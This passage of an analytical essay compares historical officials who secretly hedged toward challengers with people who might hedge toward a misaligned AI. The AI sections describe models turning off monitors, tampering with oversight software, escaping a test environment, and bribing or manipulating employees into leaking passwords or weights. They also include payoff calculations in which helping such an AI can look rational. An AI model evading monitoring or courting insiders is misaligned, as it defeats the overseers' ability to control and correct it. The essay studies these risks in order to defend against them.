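Cabello's aide said Cabello would meet Americans only with Maduro's permission. Maduro then announced on television that he had authorised months of such contacts. That may have been true, but it was also a clever response to the leak, because it made Cabello look obedient and avoided the quarrel the Americans hoped for. An article republished by WOLA (2019), a Washington research and advocacy group, quotes one analyst who suspected the leaks were a psychological operation and another who thought Maduro's circle was looking for a way to stay out of an American jail. Cabello remained one of Maduro's chief lieutenants for the next six years.

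### What Rodríguez reportedly promised

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Delcy Rodríguez and her brother Jorge, the president of the National Assembly, had secretly approached the United States. The Miami Herald's *Delcy Rodríguez denies report she betrayed Maduro* (2026) summarises the article, which cited four people involved at high levels in the discussions. According to the Guardian, the contacts began in autumn 2025, and the siblings assured American and Qatari officials through intermediaries that they would welcome Maduro's departure and cooperate afterwards. Qatar was on good terms with Washington, and its ruling family had ties to Delcy Rodríguez.

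Rodríguez's job already involved regular talks with the Americans about deportation flights and prisoners, so a message from her to Washington would not have looked strange, and she did not need a false passport like General Castellano's. In October the Miami Herald had reported a failed proposal, again through Qatar, for her to lead a transitional government while Maduro retired somewhere safe. She denounced that report. The Guardian's sources said that she and her brother did not go behind Maduro's back until late autumn.

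In late November President Trump told Maduro by phone to leave power, and Maduro refused. One American told the Guardian that by December Rodríguez was sending the message "Maduro needs to go". Another source quoted her as promising to work with "whatever is the aftermath".

The same sources said that she would not help to remove him. "She feared him," one explained. The payoff model gives some idea of why an official might stop at this point. Suppose that the presidency would be worth 150 to her, that a promise carries a 2 percent risk of detection and active help a 20 percent risk, and that her help would raise the chance of Maduro's fall from 0.5 to 0.8. The promise is then worth about 120 and the help about 92. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

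In this report's terms she was hedging, whereas an official who told the Americans where Maduro slept would have been a secret defector. But a promise about what will happen after a leader's removal can still affect whether he is removed. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), which also summarises the Guardian's article, Secretary of State Marco Rubio came to see her assurances as the best way to prevent chaos after Maduro's removal. If fear of chaos had been holding the Americans back, she gave them a reason to go ahead, even though she did not help them remove him.

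Reuters reported in the same month that Cabello, by then interior minister, had been in contact with the Trump administration since early 2025, directly and through intermediaries. According to the full story in Arab News, they talked about the American sanctions against him and his indictment for drug trafficking. The talks were still going on in the weeks just before the raid, and the two sides have been in touch since. The Americans warned him not to use his police or the armed ruling-party militants against the opposition. Reuters could not establish whether they had discussed who would govern Venezuela. It is therefore unknown what he promised, if anything, and the evidence that he was hedging is weaker than the evidence that she was.

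### The weekend of 3 January

On 2 January Rodríguez discussed economic plans with Maduro and a Chinese delegation. Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) recounts her later interview with The New Yorker, in which she said Maduro lent her his plane when she mentioned a trip to Margarita, a resort island off the coast. A few hours after she landed, American forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas and flew them out to face trial in New York. Venezuela's attorney general said the raid killed as many as 120 people.

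Cortellessa reports in *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (Time, July 2026) that one of Rodríguez's first calls was to the Emir of Qatar. Qatari officials helped arrange a conference call with Rubio that afternoon. Rodríguez asked whether Maduro was alive, and the Americans sent photographs of him in a helicopter. Rubio told her to meet American demands or face more military pressure, and she agreed.

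Delcy Rodríguez at first publicly condemned the "kidnapping" of Maduro. On 4 January Trump said that if she did not cooperate she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro". Fortune (2026) reported that she invited the American government the same day to work with her on "an agenda of cooperation". She took the oath as acting president the next day.

Her quick agreement fits the Guardian's account but is weak evidence for it. An official who had never contacted the Americans might have agreed just as quickly after they had abducted her president from a military base.

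### Whom to believe

Rodríguez's office called the Guardian's report "fake" without giving details. In July 2026 she told the Spanish journalist Javier Negre in an interview that she had made no secret agreement to bring Maduro down, according to Gestión's *¿Delcy Rodríguez pactó con TRUMP la captura de MADURO?* (2026). Pulzo's *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro* (2026) adds that the operation took her by surprise. In November she again denied any part in the capture.

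Most of this is compatible with the Guardian's report, and only the word "fake" directly contradicts its sources. They also said that she took no part in the raid, and she could have promised to cooperate after Maduro's removal without knowing when or how it would happen.

She has good reasons to deny even a promise. She governs with Maduro's old colleagues, and by June longtime loyalists were publicly discussing rumours that an insider had betrayed him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the anonymous sources also had their own interests. American officials had left most of Maduro's government in place, and they could justify that decision more easily if its new leader had been cooperative all along. The anonymous official of 2019 had also said that such contacts were meant to set Maduro's followers against one another, so a leak about them may have served the same purpose.

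Hours after the raid Trump said "we've spoken to her numerous times". That could be confirmation, or he may have meant only the talks about deportation flights that his officials had been having with her for months. Secret contact of some kind seems likely, given several sources and a plausible channel, but the exact words of her promises are much less certain.

### Rewards since the capture

Rodríguez has kept the presidency. ABC News' *As her 180-day mandate expires, Venezuela's acting leader defends quake response* (2026) reported that her mandate as interim leader was running out in early July. But she was still in office at the start of December, when RTVE's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos a presos políticos* (2026) covered her promise to pardon political prisoners. The United States lifted its sanctions on her in April and on her brother in October. In return, Washington receives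 most of Venezuela's oil revenue and releases it only when her government meets agreed conditions. Cortellessa reports that she consulted Rubio about her choice of defence minister.

Cabello's position is stranger. He declared after the raid that Venezuela would not surrender, but he stayed on as interior minister and oversaw the detainee releases that Trump had announced. After earthquakes struck in June, he toured damaged sites with the American chargé d'affaires and met the general whose command had led the raid. The Irish Times' *‘It is bewildering’* describes the reaction of opposition politicians, many of whom blame him for two decades of imprisonment and torture. La Verdad's *EE. UU. ratifica oferta de recompensa de $25 millones por Diosdado Cabello* (2026) reported that the State Department confirmed in September that its $25 million reward for him still stood. La Verdad's *Diosdado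 Cabello, Tarek Saab y familiares de Maduro siguen sancionados* (2026) reported that he was still on the sanctions list in October.

Cabello had reportedly been in contact for longer than Rodríguez but has received less. The Americans could use her knowledge of the oil industry, whereas they mainly needed him not to cause trouble. Keeping the reward for his arrest in force gives him a reason to keep behaving well, which a pardon would have removed.

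In Venezuela, a hedger did better than an open defector, contrary to the payoff model's assumption that open defectors usually do better because they risked more. María Corina Machado, who had led the opposition to Maduro, was still in exile in July, while his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, governed the country. Trump said that Machado was not respected in Venezuela. Rodríguez controlled a working government, which she could offer to the Americans only because she had never broken with Maduro.

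### Marlborough, Godolphin and the exiled king

In 1688 William of Orange landed in England with a Dutch army, and King James II fled to France. John Churchill, soon to be Earl of Marlborough, had deserted James for William during the invasion. By about 1691, with William now the incumbent and James the challenger, Churchill was in touch with James's agents, apologising for his desertion and asking for a pardon. Sidney Godolphin, who ran William's Treasury, was also in touch with them.

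These men gave James's supporters, the Jacobites, many kind words but little help. According to Jacobite accounts, Marlborough promised to bring over part of the army and then found reasons to wait. Admiral Edward Russell, another of their contacts, reportedly warned them that if he met the French fleet he would fight it, even with James on board. In May 1692 he met the fleet and defeated it, which ended James's hopes of invading England that year.

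Some historians have accused Marlborough of doing real harm. A letter to James in Marlborough's name, dated May 1694, disclosed a coming English attack on Brest, which failed with heavy losses. But only a French version survives, among the papers of James's court. Winston Churchill, Marlborough's descendant and biographer, argued that it was a forgery and that the French already knew about the attack. Churchill was not a neutral judge, but a single translated copy from the exiles' files is poor evidence for such serious treason.

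These contacts did not stay secret. William dismissed Marlborough in January 1692, apparently in part because he distrusted him. That May the government sent Marlborough to the Tower because of a forged document that an informer had arranged to have hidden in a bishop's flowerpot, and released him after about six weeks. In 1696 a captured Jacobite, Sir John Fenwick, accused Marlborough, Godolphin, Russell and a secretary of state of dealing with James. Godolphin left office, but Parliament condemned Fenwick and he was beheaded. William apparently knew a good deal about his ministers' contacts, but he needed capable men, and in 1701 he gave Marlborough command of the English forces in the Netherlands.

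Under Queen Anne, Marlborough won the battle of Blenheim against James's French protectors, while Godolphin raised the money for the war. Godolphin died in 1712 without ever declaring for the Stuarts. Marlborough reportedly sent money to James's son as late as 1715, the same year he helped put down a rising in the son's favour as head of the army.

In the payoff model, with a detection risk of 1 percent and a reward of 60, hedging becomes worthwhile once the challenger has a 3 percent chance of winning. Marlborough and Godolphin could think a few polite messages worthwhile without expecting or wanting a restoration. William's tolerance kept the risk low, and they gave James so little that he could hardly have proved much against them.

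### How long hedging lasted

The dates below run from the first contact that anyone has documented or reported to the first open commitment to the challenger.

| Who | First known contact | Open commitment | Lead time | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badoglio's government, Italy | 4 August 1943 | 8 September 1943 | 5 weeks | An Allied deadline and a threat to publish the negotiations |
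| Karl Wolff | 3 March 1945 | 2 May 1945 | 2 months | Defeat in the field and Hitler's death |
| Hungarian government | Summer 1942 | 15 October 1944 | More than 2 years | The Soviet advance and a preliminary armistice |
| Delcy Rodríguez | Autumn 2025 (reported) | 4 January 2026 | 1 to 4 months | Maduro's removal and an American ultimatum |
| Diosdado Cabello | Early 2025 (reported), after a contact in 2019 | No clear date; he appeared with American officials in July 2026 | About 18 months, counting from 2025 | Maduro's removal |
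| Godolphin | About 1691 | Never | None; he died in 1712 | Nothing |
| Marlborough | About 1691 | Never | None; contacts reportedly lasted until 1715 | Nothing |

Under the payoff model, hedging should last for years only if the hedger communicates little or the incumbent prefers not to look. Both conditions held for Marlborough and Godolphin. The second held for Hungary, since Hitler was slow to act on his suspicions. Italy and Wolff each exchanged envoys, radio messages and military information at a pace they could not have kept up for long.

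The sample is small, and it is biased because it includes only cases that people found out about. The lead times are also minimums. If nobody had leaked Cabello's meeting in 2019, his first known contact would date from more than five years later. An average of the completed cases would leave out the longest hedges, which never ended in commitment.

### What ends it

The effect of exposure on a hedger depends on who holds the evidence. An incumbent who has it will usually arrest the hedger, as happened to Himmler's lawyer Langbehn, while a hedger exposed to the challenger's evidence may no longer be able to back out, as the Italian royal council realised in 1943. Exposure changed little for Marlborough in the end because William still wanted to use him.

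A deadline takes away the option of waiting only if the official believes in it. In December 2025 the Americans offered Maduro safe passage to Turkey if he left for good. According to State Department officials, he ignored the offer and posted videos of himself dancing. Rubio gave Rodríguez an ultimatum on the day of the raid, when she had good reason to take it seriously.

Hedging ends when the incumbent is removed, because nobody is left to hedge against. Officials who had stayed loyal now change sides too, and the new power can't tell from their public statements who had doubts a year earlier. An earlier secret contact may be the only thing that sets a hedger apart, if somebody on the winning side remembers it. Hitler's death had a similar effect on some German commanders in Italy.

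Hedging can also fade out without any of these events. The challenger may lose, or it may not replace a messenger who dies. An official who lets a contact lapse has no reason to mention it afterwards.

### The hedgers nobody hears about

Nobody knows how often officials hedge toward a challenger that goes on to lose, and counting the known cases would give a misleading answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 officials who hedge, half do so toward a challenger that wins and half toward one that loses. Historians might learn about 40 percent of the first group, because they go over openly or boast about it later, but only 5 percent of the second, because the incumbent catches them or their letters turn up in an archive. Historians would then know of 20 hedgers who backed a winner and two or three who backed a loser, so nearly nine in ten known hedgers would have backed a winner, when the true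 figure was half.

The Jacobites are a partial exception because the exiled court kept papers that were later published. But those papers probably overstate how many of James's supposed friends were really hedging, because agents who had to report progress to a king in exile had every reason to present a minister's politeness as a promise.

How officials describe their own hedging depends largely on who will judge them. Rodríguez, who needs the cooperation of Maduro's former followers, denies that she made a deal with his enemies. Officials who face a court set up by the winners have an incentive to say that they did make such a deal.

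### Pétain's double game

Marshal Philippe Pétain headed the Vichy government from 1940 to 1944. At his trial in Paris in the summer of 1945, his defence was that he had shielded the French from the Germans while secretly keeping an understanding with Britain. If so, he had played a double game, with Germany as the incumbent power and Britain as the challenger.

At his trial, Pétain could point to contacts with the British. The philosopher Louis Rougier went to London with Pétain's knowledge in October 1940 and met Churchill the day after Pétain shook hands with Hitler at Montoire. Rougier later wrote of an agreement under which Britain would ease its blockade and leave the French colonies alone if Vichy did not give the Germans its fleet or bases. In 1945 the British government denied making any such agreement. The court sentenced Pétain to death, and General de Gaulle commuted the sentence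 to life imprisonment.

Many French people went on believing that Vichy had played some version of the double game. In 1972 the American historian Robert Paxton challenged this belief in *Vichy France*, using captured German records, which were useful because the Germans who wrote them had no stake in Pétain's trial. Paxton found that Vichy's leaders had repeatedly sought a wider partnership with Germany and that Hitler, who mainly wanted a quiet and profitable France, had shown little interest. Vichy did hold talks with Britain, but they were limited to matters such as food and the blockade, which it would have wanted to discuss whichever side it favoured.

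Vichy sometimes gave Germany more than it asked for, whereas a government playing for time would probably have given less. Vichy issued its first statute against the Jews in October 1940 without a German order. In 1941 it let German aircraft use airfields in Syria, and its troops then fought the British who invaded. When the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, Pétain ordered his forces to resist. His defenders cite secret telegrams in which he supposedly approved Admiral Darlan's ceasefire, but he disowned the ceasefire in public, and by then French and Allied soldiers had been killing each other for two days.

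Paxton's case looks strong against Pétain but weaker when applied to everyone who served him. Some Vichy officers hid weapons from the Germans or passed information to the British, at real risk and before anyone knew who would win. Their claims are easier to believe because the British received information from them at the time.

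## Whether people would hedge toward a misaligned AI

The officials in the earlier cases all hedged toward other people. Marlborough had served James II for years and knew roughly what a pardon from him would be worth. A misaligned AI would be a much less familiar challenger. The incumbent would be the company or government that runs the AI and can still switch it off. The people best placed to hedge would be the engineers, executives and officials whose work affects how tightly the AI is controlled.

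### What it would look like

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees in a new model's activity logs that it turned off a monitoring program, and she records this as a software fault. A civil servant drafting restrictions on the same model asks for another round of consultation, which delays them until spring. An executive mentions to the model, while it helps him plan a meeting, that he argued against retraining it. All three otherwise work normally.

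Perhaps none of them is hedging. The engineer may believe it was a fault, or she may not want to be the person who delays a launch. An omission is a hedge only if the person has some hidden tie to the AI, which here means at least expecting it to notice the favour and one day repay it. The executive has told the model himself, but the engineer may not have to, because if the model also reads the company's fault reports, it can see who closed hers. Someone could even do a favour for an AI that nobody has built yet, hoping it will read the old records.

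Much of what Wolff offered Dulles was also inaction, which leaves few traces. Active help would be secret defection, such as giving the model a password or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server.

### The case for expecting it

An engineer could contact a misaligned AI without a courier or a cover story, because she already uses it at work. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in many roles and at every level of an AI company will probably work with its internal systems, so the AI could try to influence any of them. It might use incentives (bribes or threats), persuasion or deception. Bribery comes closest to hedging. AI companies attract very ambitious people, and Dassanayake and colleagues think a small fraction of them might compromise security for extreme personal gain.

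In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how an AI takeover might happen. Shulman thought a misaligned AI could seek help by handing over some valuable technology at once, which the other side could check, and promising "a better deal afterwards". It could add that if they refused, somebody else might accept. He was talking mostly about governments that had fallen behind in AI, and Patel hoped none would be stupid enough to accept. But the argument that somebody else will take the deal may work even better on an engineer, who knows that her company has many other engineers.

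A commenter on an AI safety forum argued that misaligned AIs would rather help later AIs than humans, because humans are bad at coordinating and at keeping promises. The commenter imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI and was no better organised than present-day humanity. In that position, the commenter would probably side with the AIs, and would expect a reasonable chance of getting something in return.

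The comment shows that a thoughtful person can find an AI's gratitude more believable than a government's, but it is far from a plan to betray anyone. The commenter owed the aliens nothing, whereas an engineer has friends and perhaps children on the incumbent's side. Someone who already felt oppressed by a human government might reason as the commenter did without having to imagine aliens.

An essay on another forum predicts that some people would turn traitor because they agreed with the AI's goals, and others because they cared about the AI itself, as a companion that had advised and comforted them for years. The author called the essay half an April Fools' joke and did not estimate how many such people there would be. If they exist, most of them wouldn't be hedging, because someone devoted to an AI would help it whatever its chances, much as Oster warned the Dutch when Germany was winning.

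Dassanayake and colleagues describe a milder version that seems more likely, in which an AI persuades employees that its welfare matters morally and that the safety measures wrong it. These employees would believe they were doing the right thing, and some might openly argue for looser restrictions.

Employers could easily miss the ones who kept quiet. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that capable insiders act covertly and that the best may never be found. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that governments' insider-threat programmes have yet to adapt to AI models that work inside agencies and might act against them. A programme that doesn't monitor the AI is unlikely to look for staff who help it.

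### A challenger that people can see

Italian officials began to hedge when the Allies were already in Sicily, out of reach of the Italian police. A misaligned AI, by contrast, starts out on computers that the incumbent owns. If it shows its strength, both potential hedgers and the people who can switch it off learn that it is a contender. Chan recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters* that OpenAI publicly disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into another company's systems.

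A cautious AI would therefore stay hidden. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AIs secretly take over the software that is supposed to control them, and everything appears to go well while humans build the data centres and robots that the AIs will later use. People wouldn't hedge toward these AIs because they wouldn't know their power was being challenged, and the AIs would hardly need them to, since society would already be helping them unknowingly.

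Hedging is thus most likely in the period when an AI is visible enough for some people to think it could win, but too strong or too useful for others to shut down. That period could be short. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to rise in sudden jumps. If the AI's apparent chances of winning rose as suddenly, most people would have no time to hedge.

This is a good reason to doubt that thousands of people would hedge for years, but it is less reassuring about the few dozen who work most closely with a system and might see signs of trouble months before anyone else.

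### Logs, tests and informers

Parrilli delivered the Allies' messages to Wolff from memory, but a conversation with an AI system is in writing, and the employer usually keeps a copy. Suppose an employee has one incriminating conversation a week, and each has a 0.5 percent chance that somebody reads and understands it. The chance that somebody does so at least once in a year is about 23 percent. In the earlier model, hedging stops being worthwhile at roughly that level of risk, even for someone who expects a reward of 60.

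The risk also continues after the conversations end. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned, predicts that humans will later have much better tools for judging whether an early AI kept its side of a bargain. People could presumably also use those tools to search old transcripts for disloyal employees.

A person who receives an offer that seems to come from an AI also has to work out who is making it. It could be a misaligned AI, the company's own security staff, a foreign intelligence service, or a model playing a role that something in the conversation suggested. Best and Stevens fell for "Major Schämmel" even though they met him in person, and an employee who sees only text has much less to go on.

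The AI has the same difficulty with the employee. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers often place AIs in simulated situations without telling them, so an AI has reason to doubt any offer it receives. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly predicts that AIs will recognise that an apparent chance to take over might be a test. An engineer's offer to leave a door unlocked would look like part of such a test. She could prove she was sincere by giving something up, as Wolff did when he released his two prisoners, but that would leave evidence her employer could also find.

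The AI might also report her. If the model is aligned, she has confessed to an AI that is loyal to the company. Even a misaligned model might report her in exchange for payment. Transformer describes proposals to pay AIs for admitting their own misconduct or informing on other copies of themselves, and a company could also pay for the names of human accomplices. The payments could be small if the AI were trained to prefer modest, likely payments to long shots, as Forethought proposes. Forethought calculates that such an AI would cooperate for about 10 cents a day if it believed it had a 50 percent chance of a successful rebellion and a 51 percent chance that humans would pay it as promised.

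She may also be seeking favour with the wrong AI. A promise from one chat session may not bind the same model in another, as Transformer points out, and the company may replace the model within months. Redwood Research argues that early misaligned AIs should expect more capable successors, whose goals may well differ from theirs. An early AI might help its successors in the hope that they will reward it, but Redwood considers this generally less promising than a deal with humans, because an AI can't agree terms with something that doesn't exist yet. A human who does favours for today's model in the hope that next year's will reward her is taking the same gamble, and she has less insight than the early AI into how either model thinks.

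### Would an AI that had won pay its debts?

An AI that had taken over completely might never need human help again, and in Myerson's theory a ruler in that position has no reason to pay anybody.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, argues that humanity should not make deals with such an AI. Humans often keep promises even when they would gain by cheating, because they have a sense of honour that evolved in groups where people dealt with each other repeatedly. An AI's training probably won't produce the same instinct, and nobody can punish a superintelligent AI for cheating. Most of this argument also applies to deals made by individuals.

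Binding promises are possible in theory without honour or courts. In work published in 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote programs that could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or cheat. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots will cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. But this works only because each can inspect the other, and humans can't inspect an AI well enough to know how it will behave once it is far more capable. An AI might therefore keep its promises to other AIs that can inspect it, but cheat humans.

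Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion from the study of war. When one side is growing stronger, it can't easily commit to today's terms, because later it will be able to demand better ones. A hedger would face this problem with an AI, since he would make the bargain when the AI was weakest and collect when it was strongest.

*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* gives a reason for more optimism: AIs may follow norms such as honesty and promise-keeping and so hesitate to break a deal. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals but predicts that they will stop as they become superintelligent. It would be odd, though perhaps not impossible, for an AI to feel bound by its promises to an engineer but free to overthrow every government.

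Shulman observes that treating helpers well might take few of an AI's resources. If the AI ruled the world, keeping one engineer in comfort would take almost none. But it could still have no reason to reward her, and Shulman's own historical example is discouraging. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire were local allies of the Spanish, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. An AI's good conduct early on would prove little, because it would have a strong reason to keep its promises while humans could still switch it off.

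A person could avoid the problem by taking payment now, in money or useful secrets. That would be ordinary bribery, and because the person would be paid no matter who won, they would have little reason to consider the AI's chances.

### Two sets of payoffs

People who accept most of these points can still disagree about whether anyone would hedge, because they make different assumptions about what life under the AI would be like. The payoff model shows how much these assumptions matter. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

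Suppose someone thinks that a victorious AI would leave ordinary people much as loyal officials were in the earlier examples, out of office but alive, and would barely favour its secret friends. Loyalty is then worth 0 if the AI wins, and the reward for hedging, $r$, is 10. With the detection risk, $q$, at 0.05, the payoffs are

$$\text{Loyalty} = 100 - 100p, \qquad \text{Hedging} = 90 - 85.5p.$$

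Hedging beats loyalty only when $p$, the AI's chance of winning, is above 0.69. By then open defection is better than either, so hedging is never the best choice. (This result depends on the model's assumption that open defectors get 100. If the AI gave them only 10 as well, hedging would be best from about 0.69 to 0.97, but anyone who thought the AI less likely to win would still stay loyal.)

Now suppose someone expects the AI to do something terrible to people who stayed loyal (worth −1,000) and to spare those who hedged (worth 0). The detection risk is still 0.05.

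$$\text{Loyalty} = 100 - 1{,}100p, \qquad \text{Hedging} = 90 - 95p.$$

Hedging beats loyalty once $p$ exceeds about 1 percent, and it beats open defection until $p$ reaches about 64 percent. A person could be 98 percent sure that humans will stay in control and still do better by hedging.

Distrust of the AI changes this less than one might expect. If the same person sees only a one in ten chance that the AI would really spare hedgers, hedging starts to pay at about 7 percent. (The figure is nearer 10 percent if the AI would treat hedgers whom humans had caught no better than the loyal.)

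| Payoff if the AI wins: loyal | Payoff if the AI wins: hedger | Hedging becomes the best choice at ($q = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 16 percent |
| 0 | 10 | Never |
| −1,000 | 0 | 1 percent |
| −1,000 | −900 on average | 7 percent |

The −1,000 cases require an AI that sorts people by their past conduct. An AI that was indifferent to humans would have no reason to do so, and if it killed everyone, having hedged would not help. Shulman describes an AI that might sort people, by releasing a deadly disease and saving those who surrendered. But that AI would be rewarding surrender at the time of the attack, and people who can surrender then don't need to start doing it favours years earlier.

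Other people expect an AI takeover to do much less harm. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans toward the view in its title, partly because today's AIs seem kinder than the sort of person who would seize power. Someone who agreed might feel less guilt about helping an AI, but would also have less reason to hedge because they would have less to fear if it took over.

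Under the second set of payoffs, a hedger could also harm others much more than herself. If her omission raises the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, her payoff falls by about one point, while each loyal colleague's falls by 11. Wolff's interests conflicted with his colleagues' too, but the Allies were not going to kill them all.

### Hedging toward the people who control the AI

Someone who rejects the arguments about misaligned AI can still expect AI to make a company or a state extremely powerful. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power, for example by taking control of military robots or planning a conventional coup. A regulator who thought a company might become that powerful would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

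A regulator can hedge toward a company much more easily than toward an AI. He can see the company, meet its executives, and hope for a job there in two years. If he softens a rule, he can say that the company's arguments persuaded him, which may be true. The promise of a job is fairly believable as long as the company needs people who understand government. It becomes less believable if AI does most of the company's work and fighting, because rulers who depend on machines have less reason to reward human supporters.

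Countries face a similar choice, though they mostly make it in the open. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls it a "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. Even if the superpower won and kept control of its AI, the ally would have no recourse against anything the superpower did. Forethought nevertheless advises democratic middle powers to help the United States, arguing that the United States needs them to beat China and that nobody yet knows who will win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada as leaving their options open for now.

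Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considers the United Arab Emirates a valued partner of the United States, not a vassal. The Emirates used their capital, energy and location to bargain for access to advanced models and a place in the American network of data centres. They were wise to get these benefits while their help was still useful, which Vietinghoff failed to do in 1945. But the supplier can later withdraw access to a model, so that benefit may be less secure than it looks.

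Hedging toward people could also help a misaligned AI. An engineer who hides a warning sign about the AI to please a chief executive helps the AI as much as one who hides it to please the AI. Shulman thinks human factions might carry out much of humanity's subjugation as they compete with one another. The factions would not need to know they were helping the AI.

### What institutions could do

If hedging is most likely to take the form of omissions, employers should worry most about warnings that never arrive. An engineer may stay silent only because she fears for her job, and someone who is hedging can give the same excuse. Protecting people who report problems weakens that excuse. This works better if reports go to more than one person, including someone outside the team that wants to launch the model, and if they don't pass through the AI system they concern. Otherwise the AI, or one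 manager sympathetic to it, can suppress a warning.

Amnesty is trickier. Someone may drift into compromising contact with an AI through a series of ordinary conversations, much as the Nicaraguan peasant became a courier for the contras. She should be able to disclose it early without losing her career, because otherwise the AI could use the threat of exposure to control her. The protection could cover conversations and small omissions but not handing over passwords or weights. Companies should be wary of paying for confessions. Transformer reports a worry that AIs offered money for evidence of their own scheming might scheme to produce evidence they could sell, and employees might do the same. Companies can at least check a confession against the transcripts, whereas Otto Wagner had to rely on Hatz's own account of what he had told the Americans.

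That requires trustworthy transcripts. Shulman stresses that a capable AI might tamper with the software used to monitor it, so at least one copy of the record should be stored where the AI cannot change it. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend monitoring conversations between staff and models for signs of manipulation. But researchers who test models have to talk to them about escape and betrayal, and other employees may sincerely believe that AIs deserve better treatment. If a company punishes these people along with real hedgers, everyone will learn to talk about such things in private.

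An official channel for negotiating with AIs would help distinguish legitimate bargaining from hedging. Redwood Research suggests a foundation that would hold payments for AIs and represent their interests, and Transformer describes a proposal for companies to mark genuine offers to AIs with a credible label. Some forum commenters object that a culture of bargaining with misaligned AIs would encourage individual researchers to negotiate on their own. It might, but if an official channel existed, an employee could no longer defend a secret bargain by saying there was no proper way to make one.

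## What people's present behaviour toward AI systems shows

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an official secretly courting an AI system as a future ruler. That doesn't prove nobody has tried. Historians rarely find out about hedging toward a challenger that hasn't won, and an engineer who hedges by closing a fault report early leaves no incriminating letter. But the lack of cases is probably because few people yet think an AI might rule them, so few have a reason to hedge.

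The available evidence is indirect. Pollsters have asked people why they say please to chatbots, and psychologists have tested whether people do what an AI suggests. Almost none of these people had a post to lose, and most risked nothing.

### Saying please

Since ChatGPT appeared, users have joked that they thank it so that the machines will spare them. Scientific American calls this a running gag and quotes someone who posted in December 2022 that people who skip "please" and "thank you" have clearly never seen a sci-fi movie.

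In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, about half of them used AI, and 67 percent of the American users and 71 percent of the British ones were polite to it. Among the polite Americans, 82 percent said they were polite because it is "nice" to say please and thank you, and the other 18 percent "in case there's ever an AI uprising". Among the polite Britons, the figures were 83 and 17 percent. Those who cited an uprising made up about 12 percent of AI users in each country, or roughly 60 people altogether.

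The quoted words are TechRadar's, and it does not print the options that respondents saw. But the two reasons add up to 100 percent in both countries, so people probably had to pick one of them. Anyone who felt like making a joke had an obvious way to do it, and nobody could answer that politeness gets better results out of a chatbot, as one executive in the same article claims it does. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* describes the fear as "tongue-in-cheek". (It also gives 18 percent as the figure from the previous poll. TechRadar's reading at least fits its other numbers, since 18 percent of 67 percent is 12 percent.)

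A survey of 2,000 Americans comes a little closer to showing hedging. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 39 percent think people's past behaviour towards AI will one day "be taken into account somehow". A hedger has to believe something like this, because a favour can't help them if the AI never notices it. But "somehow" could also mean that a company uses old chats to decide which customers to serve first.

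Larger polls show that politeness to AI is common but show little about why people are polite. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43 percent of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries regularly say please or thank you. In YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), 3,516 American adults answered a question about good manners.

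Even people who sincerely fear an uprising take no risk by being polite to AI systems, since no employer punishes an engineer for thanking a chatbot. In the payoff model, when the risk of detection is zero, hedging beats loyalty if the challenger has any chance of winning, so a person can be polite "just in case" while thinking an uprising absurd. The surveys show that many people know the idea of staying on an AI's good side, but they provide almost no evidence of how many would hide a fault report for the same reason.

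### Roko's basilisk

Some people have taken a similar idea much more seriously. In 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to bring it into existence. Readers named the thought experiment after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger.

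Punishment normally can't influence what people did before anyone threatened them with it. Roko tried to get around this with decision theories in which an agent considers how its choice is logically connected to other agents' choices, as well as what its actions cause. Suppose a person in 2010 can predict that a future AI will punish people who didn't help create it. The prediction frightens her into helping, and the AI exists sooner. Roko argued that this gives the AI a reason to be the kind that punishes. People who never heard of the idea are safe, since the threat could not have influenced them.

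The AI in this story was supposed to be benevolent. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was attacking a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, about what goal an ideal AI should have, and that he used Yudkowsky's own decision theory against it.

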